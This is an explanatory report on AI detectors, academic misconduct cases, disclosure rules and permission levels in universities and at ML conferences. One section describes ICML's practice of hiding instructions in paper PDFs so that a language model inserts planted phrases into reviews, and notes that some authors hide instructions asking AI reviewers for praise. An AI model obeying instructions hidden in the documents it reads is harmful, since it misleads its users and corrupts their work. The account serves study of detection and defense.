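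- Southampton declined to renew because of concerns that Turnitin used students' work to train AI, which the company denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026).
- University College London was reconsidering its use of Turnitin over similar concerns in November, as Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported.

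Not all of these are verdicts on accuracy, and universities have not all moved in the same direction. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about detectors. Some had stopped using them and one had never started, while many said a detector's result could not be conclusive. The University of Chicago, where Jabarian and Imas work, now offers Pangram to its teachers and cites their study as the reason for choosing it. The university tells teachers that a Pangram result is not enough by itself to conclude that a student broke the rules, and that they should tell students in the syllabus if they plan to use it. Similarly, the University of Kansas writes in *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* that a detection tool provides "information, not an indictment".

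### What courts and an ombudsman decided

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge overturned a finding against Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student. Newby had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support program. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, his professor reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it.

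The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin was accurate. She found that the professor had undermined his accusation by emailing Newby to suggest that he contest it. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and the integrity officer had ignored the results from the other two detectors and then decided the appeal against his own decision. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that the professor had relied on ten years of grading and the essay's content as well as the score. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the university could have interviewed the tutors and examined the files used to write the essay, which might well have settled the matter.

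Five days after the Adelphi ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. Brown's (2026) *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* reports that the university's panel relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, Yang's inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, not on AI-detection evidence. Yang had months of notice and a hearing at which his advocate could question witnesses. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* adds that the chair stopped the advocate from generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, on the ground that the panel did not create new evidence.

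American courts mostly ask whether a university followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision. That explains why Yang lost and Newby won, but neither ruling settles whether the student used AI. Using graders instead of software doesn't remove the risk of error. One grader in Yang's case had compared his answers with a chatbot's, but correct answers to the same exam question often look alike. The admissions officers who judged essays for Isley and colleagues did only moderately better than guessing, though people who use AI a lot are apparently much better at it.

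In England and Wales, students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman for higher education. The OIA's *Casework note* says that the university must prove the accusation and give the student all the relevant evidence, including detector reports. It also says the university should consider whether its suspicions are biased against disabled students or those writing in a second language. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarizes five cases. The OIA upheld two complaints in full and one in part, and rejected one from a student who had admitted undeclared AI use in a dissertation. In the fifth, the university offered to look at the case again.

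The partly upheld complaint shows how a flag can influence the rest of a case. After Turnitin flagged an international student's work, the panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The OIA also found that the panel had not asked for notes or drafts, although the university's procedures said it would. There are only five published examples, and the OIA says it receives few such complaints, so these cases can't show how often panels go wrong.

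### What other evidence costs the innocent

The most obvious way to check a flag is to ask for drafts. Suppose 80% of innocent writers can produce convincing drafts and 10% of AI users can fake them. Of the 990 flagged writers in the first example, checking drafts clears 72 of the 90 innocent ones and 90 of the 900 guilty ones. The share of remaining suspects who are innocent falls from 9% to 2%. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, that share falls from 52% to about 20%, and about 20 innocent writers remain under suspicion because they have no convincing drafts to show.

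Both percentages are invented, and the second could rise. The Idaho chapter describes a student who faked a document's history with an autotyper, software that types out finished text as if a person were composing it. Tools such as Grammarly Authorship record how someone wrote a document, but critics regard logging every keystroke as surveillance. Tulane University describes students saving screen recordings and keystroke logs in case they later have to prove authorship. According to Dataconomy, accused students at Australian Catholic University, which used Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, felt compelled to hand over private data. Drafts may also not persuade a university. In the OIA's fifth case, a student supplied earlier versions and the correct sources, but the university gave more weight to the fake references in the essay and could not show how it had considered the rest.

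Talking to students about their essays intrudes less on their privacy but takes more time. A 20-minute conversation with each of the 990 flagged writers would take 330 hours of staff time, not counting preparation and writing up records. Aformeziem, who wants universities to rely more on oral defenses, concedes that this kind of assessment takes more staff time per student, and thinks this is why universities turned to software.

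A conversation also tests whether the student understands the essay, which isn't quite the same as whether they wrote it. A student can study a chatbot's essay the night before, and one who wrote their own may have forgotten the details by the meeting. One student whose complaint the OIA upheld said the delay had hurt their recall. The university had relied on the interview alone, shared no evidence beforehand and never asked how the student had worked on the assignment. The OIA now advises universities to allow for the time that has passed. Nervous students and those speaking a second language are also likely to do worse in conversation than on paper.

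Panels can compare an essay with the student's earlier work instead. This takes little of the student's time, but it can penalise students who have improved or had help from a tutor, and it assumes that the earlier work was the student's own. It is also unfair if the student can't see what the panel compared. The autistic student in another complaint the OIA upheld couldn't see this. That student had already been cleared after the same software flagged a different essay, and the university cleared the student again when it reconsidered the newer case.

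An investigation can harm students even if they are later cleared. Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025) reports that students at Australian Catholic University faced inquiries lasting six months. One nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" while she was under investigation, which could have kept her from getting a graduate job. The university says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and it stopped using the detector in March 2025.

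## Hidden instructions and watermarks as evidence of AI use

Inquiries like these take a long time partly because a detector only infers AI use from style, and a panel can't rule out that the student simply writes that way. An institution can instead plant a mark in advance that should appear in the finished work only if an AI handled the material. Because it chooses the mark, the institution can calculate how often the mark would appear by chance. In 2026 ICML used this method to check its peer reviewers and rejected 497 papers as a result.

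### How ICML marked its papers

Some ICML reviewers had agreed to use no AI, while others could use it for limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organizers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how they checked the first group. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both phrases in any review. People would not normally see the instruction, but a language model would read it. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review, the review usually contained the phrases. The organizers searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

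The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-author, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. In the paper's tests, an instruction to begin the review with an invented citation worked in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. In ICML's own tests, shortly before its submission deadline, the success rate was above 80% for most models. A reviewer may therefore have used AI even if the review doesn't contain the phrases.

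### Why a false match is so unlikely

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance that ICML drew any particular pair for a paper is below one in ten billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging a person is somewhat higher, because a review may contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence. A review that happens to contain eight of them contains 28 pairs, so the chance that one is the pair ICML drew is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban contained eight phrases, the chance of even one wrong flag would be at most 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure, but they published only the result and may have made different assumptions.

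A detector can't match this. Even at the 0.02% false positive rate that Pangram's makers measured on their own test documents, it would wrongly flag about 11 of 53,000 human-written reviews.

The random draw matters as much as the size of the dictionary. Rao and colleagues point out that if organizers looked for a feature that is rare in past human reviews, they would repeatedly accuse the few people who naturally write that way. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much AI text. But a reviewer's writing style doesn't make them more likely to match a phrase that the organizers drew at random for that paper. Two matches from the same reviewer are therefore much stronger evidence than one, which isn't true of two flags from a detector.

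A mark that is reliable enough for checking one suspicious review may produce too many false matches across a whole conference. Rao and colleagues also tried telling the AI to open its review with a phrase from a list of 1,200, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". The chance of a false match is at most one in 1,200 for a single review, but across 53,000 reviews that could mean up to 44 false matches.

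The invented citations offered 109,989 possibilities, too few for the standard way of handling many tests at once, which divides the tolerated risk equally among all the reviews. If organizers accept a 1% risk of any wrong flag among 10,000 reviews, each review may carry a risk of only one in a million. A match with one of 109,989 citations can't meet that standard, so organizers using this method could never flag anybody.

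Rao and colleagues have a better way to divide the risk of wrong flags among reviews. Before looking at which citation belongs to which review, they count how often any citation on the list appears in any review. Most human reviews contain none, so they add nothing to the risk. If the total is no more than 1% of 109,989, or 1,099, the organizers can flag every review that contains its own assigned citation and keep the chance of any wrong flag below 1%. If the total is higher, they set aside some reviews or citations until it falls to that level. The researchers got no false positives when they tried their tests on more than 10,000 reviews from conferences that had not planted any marks.

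These calculations cover only coincidental matches, not reviews that quote the hidden instruction, so ICML had people check the matches. ICML's ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, but a checker that sees only the review couldn't pick up the phrases from the paper.

### Punishing a broken promise

ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because they had used AI in more than half of them. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers covered by this arrangement, about 2% of all submissions. Some of the people it caught wrote to the organizers to admit it.

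Agarwal and colleagues say they found only that these reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to, and were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Kim and colleagues report that among reviewers who were allowed some AI help, the same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, almost twice the 1.5% rate under the ban. ICML punished none of these reviewers, though some had probably broken their own rule, which prohibited having AI write the review. The phrases were enough to show a violation under the complete ban, but not here, because these reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a chatbot and have it polish their text.

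The agreement was reasonably clear. ICML had warned in its policy that reviewers who broke their assigned rule could have their own papers rejected. The reviewing website showed each person's rule and repeated it on every paper. According to Agarwal and colleagues, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule ended up under the ban. But 486 people whom ICML recruited partway through the reviewing period had to accept the ban or decline to review. In a survey two months after reviewing ended, nearly 10% of reviewers were unsure which rule had applied to them, though they may have known at the time.

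### Objections and the organizers' replies

Agarwal and colleagues concede that the check is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless users, who paste in a chatbot's output. The 506 people caught were 4% to 5% of the reviewers under the ban, whereas 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using AI. The survey excluded the people ICML had caught, so if the respondents were typical, ICML caught fewer than one in five rule-breakers. This seriously limits the check as a measure of compliance. It matters less when the check is used to punish people, because a reviewer who pastes in a whole AI review does more harm to the authors than one who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem.

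The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, which the organizers treat as another reason why the true number of violations must be higher than 795. Publicity may have persuaded some reviewers to keep their promise and merely made others more careful to avoid detection, but the number of matches can't show how many did either. Some survey respondents praised the scheme but called it "already obsolete".

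NeurIPS adopted a similar check for its 2026 conference, which bars reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the organizers said they could not discuss the details without making the check less effective. A conference could at least announce that it checks for AI use without saying how. The reported NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. A match on such a phrase is strong evidence only if the organizers drew it at random from a long list or required other phrases to match too.

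Some reviewers dislike being deceived. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith" corrodes the relationship that peer review depends on. When he found hidden instructions in a paper, he wrongly assumed the authors had put them there and recommended rejection. He changed his mind only after he found more in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who do so can have all their papers rejected. The NeurIPS organizers told reviewers who reported the instructions not to penalize the papers, but a reviewer who didn't report them could have marked a paper down. ICML's figure of 0.0001 doesn't include authors wrongly penalized in this way.

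Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the ICML check because they were tired of reviewers copying and pasting AI reviews. He helped invent the method and led its use at ICML, so he isn't neutral, and authors' gratitude doesn't resolve Auer's complaint on behalf of reviewers. But an honest reviewer loses little from the deception as long as the organizers make sure nobody blames the authors.

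The instructions that conferences hide in papers serve a different purpose from those they punish authors for hiding. In a 2025 statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), ICML called hidden instructions that seek a favorable review misconduct, even if the reviewer shouldn't be using AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even though reviewers shouldn't take one. It considered instructions meant only to detect AI use acceptable. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, an author who defended hidden instructions compared them to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. The comparison fits ICML's check better than it fits an author's plea for praise, because ICML's phrases did nothing to improve a paper's chances, whereas an author whose plea succeeds gains an advantage over everyone else.

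The hardest objection to answer is that ICML rejected papers whose other authors had done nothing wrong. The organizers had warned of this in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, where Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explained that every paper had to nominate a reciprocal reviewer and that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. ICML seems to have done less than it threatened, since it describes rejecting only the papers for which the offending reviewer was the nominated one. It also had few other effective penalties, because reviewing is unpaid and someone who hands the work to a chatbot may be glad to leave the reviewer pool.

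The warning made the loss foreseeable, but co-authors had no practical way to supervise a colleague's reviewing, and ICML did not show them which AI rule the colleague was under. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, about 130 of them would have been accepted. Some survey respondents suggested barring offenders from submitting papers for several years. That would spare the co-authors of current papers, though future collaborators would have to publish without the offender.

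### Watermarks in the AI's own output

ICML's organizers call their hidden instruction a watermark, but the word more often refers to a statistical pattern that a company builds into everything its chatbot writes. When a user uploads a paper containing ICML's instruction, any company's chatbot may include ICML's phrases in its response. A statistical watermark works whatever the user uploads, but only if the company has chosen to add one.

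A simple watermark works because a chatbot often has several suitable words to choose from. The company uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and makes the chatbot slightly more likely to pick its next word from one of them. The division changes with nearly every word, so no reader would notice a pattern. Someone with the key can later work out the same divisions and count the words from the favored halves.

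A person who does not know the key will choose favored words about half the time, or about 100 times in a text of 200 words. A watermarked text might contain 130. If each word is an independent choice, the chance of a person reaching 130 by luck is less than one in 50,000. In a text of only 50 words, about the same proportion (33 favored words) would occur by luck about 1.6% of the time, so short texts are much weaker evidence. The pattern is also weak where the chatbot has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of dates.

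Google is the main company to use such a watermark for text. Its system, SynthID, has marked text from the Gemini chatbot since 2024, using a more elaborate way of favoring words. OpenAI said that year that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it, partly because it feared stigmatizing AI use by non-native English speakers. As long as some chatbots leave no mark, a text without one could still be AI-written. Teachers also need the company's help to test for a watermark, because the company holds the key.

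A watermark can be good evidence that a particular chatbot produced the words but, like a correct flag from a detector, it doesn't show what the user asked for, or whether they had permission and disclosed the use. ICML could treat its phrases as proof of a breach because each reviewer under the ban had agreed to use no AI at all. A university that also banned all AI use could treat a watermark the same way, but one that allows AI for translation or editing would still have to find out what the student used the chatbot for.

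## Whether clear permission levels improve disclosure

An institution that allows some uses of AI has to decide which ones and make sure people know. Many do this with permission levels, which sort uses into classes such as banned, allowed with disclosure, and allowed freely. They hope that people who understand the rules will break them less often and be more open about what they did.

To improve disclosure, clear permission levels would have to reduce banned use, persuade more people to disclose, or make their disclosures more informative. Only the effect on AI use has been tested in a randomized trial.

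### How the main schemes draw the lines

Traffic-light systems are the simplest permission scheme in teaching. In *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2025) on "Talk is cheap"*, Glessmer (2026) describes a range from green tasks, where students may use AI for anything, to red tasks, where they may not use it at all.

The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins and colleagues published in 2024, has five levels in its original version. The first allows no AI, the second allows help with ideas and structure, and the third allows help with editing. At the fourth, AI completes parts of the task and the student evaluates the result, and at the fifth the student may use AI throughout. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* refers teachers to the scale, but the university's faculties use different systems. Engineering and physical sciences have a standard set of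 tiers with a menu of declaration formats, while in arts and humanities the system depends on the module.

For its 2026 conference, ICML set AI permissions by reviewer instead of by task, telling each reviewer to follow one of two policies on every paper they reviewed. Under the ban, they could not use a language model at any stage, apart from tools like ordinary spelling checkers and web search. Under limited permission, they could upload the paper to a chatbot that met certain privacy conditions, ask it about background concepts and related work, and have it polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarize the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. In ICML's published example of limited use, a reviewer reads the paper with the chatbot's help, writes a summary and judgment without it, then uses it again for polishing.

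In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose two policies because any single rule would alienate many reviewers. In a survey with 74 respondents, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited permission. When the 16,824 reviewers chose a policy, only 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred limited permission and half accepted either. People who object to AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues admitted that allowing polishing would stop them from using certain detectors to find violations, and that they could not realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the privacy conditions.

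For 2027, ICLR requires authors to disclose AI use for some research tasks, including generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, implementing methods, translating, and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for others, including drafting text, making figures, and finding literature. It also supplies a template in which authors list which of the tasks that require disclosure they used AI for, which they did without AI, and which don't apply. An author who follows the template can't leave out one of these tasks without making a false statement, but ICLR doesn't require authors to use it.

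### How researchers rank the tasks

ICLR's list closely resembles one in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, for which Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists. Participants rated 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (disclosure always necessary). The average rating was 2.95.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggested making disclosure mandatory for tasks that average at least 3.5, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest. ICLR is stricter, as the table shows for some of the tasks.

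| Task | Average rating | Mohapatra and Pruthi's suggestion | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate synthetic data sets | 4.02 | Mandatory | Required |
| Propose new hypotheses | 3.54 | Mandatory | Required |
| Translate a paper | 3.31 | Recommended | Required |
| Clean and reformat a data set | 3.24 | Recommended | Required |
| Create or modify figures | 3.00 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Create or edit software code | 2.96 | Recommended | Recommended |
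| Transcribe recordings | 2.93 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Identify relevant literature | 2.46 | Optional | Recommended |

The participants cared almost as much about how closely a person supervised the AI as about the task. Compared with tasks where the survey didn't specify human involvement, ratings were 0.49 points higher when AI did most of the work with loose checking, and 0.44 lower when the author did most of it and checked the output closely. The difference between these two conditions is 0.93, compared with 1.08 between proposing hypotheses and finding literature. A list of tasks can't capture differences in supervision. For example, "Implement methods" covers both a short function that the author tested line by line and a whole program that nobody has read. ICLR's template does ask authors to describe how they checked the AI's work, though.

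The lists also overlap. ICLR requires authors to disclose using AI to implement their methods, but only recommends disclosing its use to create or edit software code. An author who had a chatbot write the code for a new method could reasonably put it under either heading, and the recommended list is more comfortable because it leaves disclosure optional.

The ratings are a rough basis for a rule, because participants disagreed widely and Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited them through professional networks and university mailing lists. People with strong views about disclosure were probably more likely to take part.

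### The effect on banned use

ICML ran a randomized trial of its two policies, and Kim and colleagues reported the results. Reviewers were eligible only if they accepted either policy and all their assigned papers came from authors who allowed limited AI use, so the trial did not override anyone's stated preference. ICML randomly placed 1,008 of these reviewers under the ban and 912 under limited permission.

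Kim and colleagues then took the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups and ran the detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It found signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under limited permission, so the ban cut the share by about a fifth. Each percentage has a margin of error of just over four points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

A written instruction and a threat changed what some reviewers did, but more than half the reviews written under the ban still showed signs of AI use. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on scores, acceptance decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were slightly longer under limited permission.

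The trial provides less evidence about permission levels in general. Every reviewer had a fairly clear rule, so the trial can't compare clear rules with vague ones or none. Under limited permission, Pangram also can't distinguish reviews that AI polished, which the policy allowed, from reviews that AI drafted, which it didn't. And the trial included only reviewers who were content with either policy. Outside the randomized groups, Pangram labeled 59% of reviews as human-written among people who had asked for the ban, compared with 29% among those who had asked for limited permission. Forcing a ban on people who want to use AI, which ICML largely avoided, might produce more violations than the trial found.

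In the anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of the 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Of the 425 with limited permission, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one use that their policy prohibited. About 24% of the 425 had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses.

Reviewers who wanted to use AI mostly ended up with limited permission, so the two groups differed from the start. We therefore can't conclude from these two percentages that partial permission causes more violations than a ban. Still, limited permission does create temptations that a ban avoids. A reviewer who has already uploaded the paper to ask about a concept can get a list of the paper's weaknesses by asking one more question.

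Some of the limits were also unclear. Two in five reviewers with limited permission had used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy did not specifically mention. Another 23% had used it to expand notes into full text, which falls between polishing and writing the whole review. Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known whether it was allowed.

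The ban restrained some people, by their own account. Among reviewers who used no AI and explained why, 62% mentioned complying with the policy.

Students give similar answers about banned use. Times Higher Education reported that most students in a study at Edinburgh Napier University denied using AI when their teachers had forbidden it, while 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it despite a ban most of the time or always. The Princeton seniors described earlier also reported much less AI use where teachers banned it. These figures depend on students admitting that they broke rules, so the true rates are probably higher.

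### Three measures of the same ban

ICML's ban is unusual because researchers measured compliance with it in three ways and got very different results.

| Method | What it counts | Share under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted any AI use | 22.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews with signs of AI, on papers under the ban | About 48% |
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% |

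Pangram's figure here is slightly lower than in the trial because it covers all papers under the ban, not just the randomized reviewers.

The survey results are hard to reconcile with the detector's. If all reviewers wrote the same number of reviews, and the 22.5% who admitted using AI used it in every one, they would account for only 22.5% of the reviews, less than half of Pangram's figure. Some people presumably denied using AI even in an anonymous survey, and heavy users may have been less likely to respond. Reviewers who won the conference's top award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the share admitting AI use only to 23.3%.

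The hidden phrases caught roughly 3% of the reviews that showed signs of AI (1.5% divided by 48%).

That figure depends heavily on the detector, which can both overcount and undercount violations. Pangram sometimes labels text as mixed after a writer accepts corrections from software like Grammarly, and ICML's ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers. If only half of the 48% were real violations, the catch rate would be about 6%. But in the tests described earlier, Pangram labeled most AI-polished reviews as human, and it can't detect that a reviewer asked a chatbot to explain the paper. If the true share of violations were 70%, the catch rate would be about 2%. Also, the 1.5% covers every review by people under the ban, while the 48% is an estimate from a sample of a few hundred reviews.

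Even if the 3% catch rate were precise, it would not describe the risk that any particular reviewer faced, because it averages over people who used chatbots in different ways. Someone who gave the marked paper to a chatbot and pasted in its review would probably have been caught, while someone who wrote their own review and had a chatbot polish it without seeing the paper ran no risk.

### The effect on how many people disclose

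No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either clear permission levels or a general rule and then compared how many disclosed. ICML's trial measured AI use, not disclosure. The remaining evidence comes mostly from single courses with no comparison group.

The best-known study is by Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London. Kohli writes in *Disclosure or Disarray?* that Gonsalves found 74% of students who used AI did not declare it, although the form was compulsory. Some summaries instead describe the 74% as students who left the coversheet declaration blank, which would include students who had nothing to declare. Loughborough University cautions in a blog post that students may misunderstand or forget a rule, as well as conceal what they did. Gonsalves told Kohli that the school did not know how students were using AI when it introduced the form around 2023.

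She concludes that universities should give "tiered use instructions" for each task instead of asking for tiered disclosure. But she says that universities have no real way to verify what students declare, and that students have no compelling reason to be truthful.

Disclosure can depend heavily on how often students are asked. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that 219 students on a London School of Economics course submitted declarations in 2023/24, and 17% said they had used AI. In a second survey, 55 of the 182 who had said no changed their answer to yes, raising the total to 42%.

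The original form missed about three-fifths of the students who eventually disclosed. Many of these 55 students may not have realized that their use counted. ChatGPT and Grammarly were the most popular tools, and students often used AI for proofreading or grammar, which people don't always think of as using AI. Others may have disclosed because they guessed that the teacher was suspicious. Clearer rules would help students who had misunderstood, but students who worried about being caught were responding to pressure. Without a group that got clearer instructions and no second request, nobody can tell how many students fell into each category.

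Reports from other courses are mixed. The University of Cape Town's *Demonstrating responsible AI use* says that all the students in one course completed a declaration and only a handful seemed dishonest. In Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’*, a teacher says that the 214 students in two editions of a course responded well to being encouraged to declare their use. *Designing for Honest AI Use*, a conference session at Virginia Tech about a course with compulsory disclosure, reports that some students engaged with the rule and others hid their use or ended up in misconduct proceedings. Teachers may not notice all the dishonesty in their courses, so the positive reports may be too optimistic.

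In the earlier model of the choice to disclose, people who admit a banned use face the sanction, while those who admit a permitted use face only the ordinary disclosure penalty. Clear permission levels should therefore make people more honest about permitted uses but hardly more honest about banned ones. A precise list also makes it easy for someone who has broken the rule to see what to leave out of a disclosure.

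Permission levels fix one weakness of a plain duty to acknowledge AI. Times Higher Education's *Four common arguments acknowledging AI use and why they are wrong* points out that a student could have AI generate an entire assignment, acknowledge this and satisfy the requirement. A rule that also limits what AI may do would prohibit this. But a student who falsely writes "I did not use AI", another of the article's examples, can evade a detailed rule as easily as a simple one.

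Jeannie Paterson, who directs a center on AI and ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that disclosure should not be the only basis for punishing students who used AI improperly, because that would favor those who lie. A teacher could encourage honesty by promising not to punish students who confess to banned use, but the ban would then mean very little.

The most critical evidence comes from Britain. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,055 students and focus groups with student representatives. Participants said that their universities had tiers and declaration forms but that the guidance often contradicted itself. One described a lecturer who banned AI, a tutor who encouraged it as a guide, and a form on which students had to declare that they hadn't used it. A languages student avoided AI partly because she thought declaring it could affect her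 marks. Her case shows how a declaration can reduce legitimate use instead of revealing it, as happened among the freelancers in Almog's experiment.

Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalize honest students while catching none of the heavy users. The evidence that they penalize honest students is fairly good, at least as a description of how some of those students feel. The claim about heavy users rests on the presumption that they are the least likely to declare, which is plausible, but the researchers did not compare anyone's declaration with their actual AI use.

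### Whether the disclosures become more informative

ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose AI use but gave them no detailed list of tasks. Only 16.1% of the disclosure statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi analyzed mentioned code. Leysen and colleagues later read the AI sections of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They excluded one that mentioned AI only as part of its method and sorted the other 159 by the most extensive AI use each disclosed.

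| Most that AI did | ICLR 2027 statements |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, or similar | 61 |
| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with the research itself, such as design or analysis | 37 |
| Research work largely on its own | 24 |

Of the 159 statements, 98 (62%) disclosed code help or something more substantial. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16%, because Leysen and colleagues recorded only the highest level in each statement. A paper in which AI gave feedback on the experimental design is among the 98 even if its authors wrote all their own code. The share that mentioned code could be anywhere from 23%, if only the 37 statements in the code category did, to 62%.

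Even 23% is higher than 16%, and the comparison understates the increase in one respect, because the 16% covers only the 64% of ICLR 2026 papers that had a statement. About 10% of all submissions that year disclosed help with code. In 2027 every paper had to have an AI section.

The new list may have contributed, but the figures can't show that it did. AI tools became much better at coding between the two conferences, so more authors probably had code help to disclose. Economics papers also disclosed far more AI use over the same period without any such list, according to Fourie's study, described earlier. The methods also differed, since Mohapatra and Pruthi had a language model label every task in each statement, whereas Leysen and colleagues assigned each statement to a single level, choosing the lowest possible one if the wording was vague. ICLR also introduced the compulsory section,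 the list of tasks and the template together, so a real improvement could have come from any of them. ICLR could test the list's effect by showing it to a random half of its authors.

The clearest sign that the template had an effect is that more statements now include authors taking responsibility for the work. Only 23% of ICLR statements did so in 2026, but most did in 2027. Greater use of AI can't easily explain this change, but the template ends with a declaration of responsibility that authors can copy. Authors should take responsibility, but readers can't learn what the AI did from a copied declaration.

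Many of the 2027 statements remained vague about what AI had done. Some mentioned "data generation" without specifying which data, or "research development" without naming a task. Most authors wrote that AI had assisted or helped, even with experiments, and Leysen and colleagues note that this wording fits any share of the work. A few statements were much plainer, such as one in which an AI assistant "executed the runs on the authors' hardware". That detail gives a reader much more reason to check the logs than "AI assisted with experiments" would.

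Smaller studies give examples of what fuller disclosure might look like. Garcia Ramos's *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use* describes an honors chemistry course at Louisiana State University where students had to record every use of AI, including the tool, the purpose and what they thought they had gained. Kohli reports that some courses at Carnegie Mellon require a full history of the student's prompts. Such records are more useful to a teacher than a level number, but they take more work, and a student can still leave out a conversation with a different chatbot.

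### Whether levels are only talk

Corbin, Dawson and Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* that traffic lights and similar schemes fail because they communicate rules without changing the assessment itself. They call such measures discursive, and a passage quoted by Carrigan (2026) puts the AI Assessment Scale and student declarations in the same class. Students "remain free to ignore" all such measures, in a phrase that Glessmer quotes. Corbin and colleagues instead want structural changes, which alter the task so that it works whether or not students follow instructions, such as supervising an exam or requiring students to explain their essays in person.

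The ICML trial is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the written rule did change behavior. But that rule had unusually strong support, more than a red light on a course page has. Reviewers had individually accepted it, saw a reminder on every paper, and knew they could lose their own submissions for breaking it.

How much partial compliance matters depends on what the rule is for. An area chair who reads several reviews of a paper can manage if some reviewers cheat. Partial compliance is a bigger problem for a university that uses an essay to certify what each student learned, because anyone relying on the grade can't tell which students followed the rule. Corbin and colleagues seem right that permission levels alone aren't enough for certification, however clear they are.

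Clear permission levels can still help students who want to follow the rules. Wonkhe describes a student who asked her department whether she could use AI on an assignment and was sent to the academic integrity lead. He also ran the module, and when she asked him, he referred her back to the academic integrity lead, his own role. She gave up and worked through the night without AI. Another student left AI transcription out of a dissertation because nobody could confirm that the rules allowed it, and missed a distinction as a result. A clear permission level would have solved both problems without a detector.

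But students in focus groups said that knowing they would have to demonstrate their understanding later influenced their behavior more than any policy. Those who expected this said they used AI to test themselves and check their reasoning, while others described working on autopilot. These are students' own accounts, and the assessment may not explain all of the difference, because people who enjoy a subject may both study harder and choose courses with oral exams.

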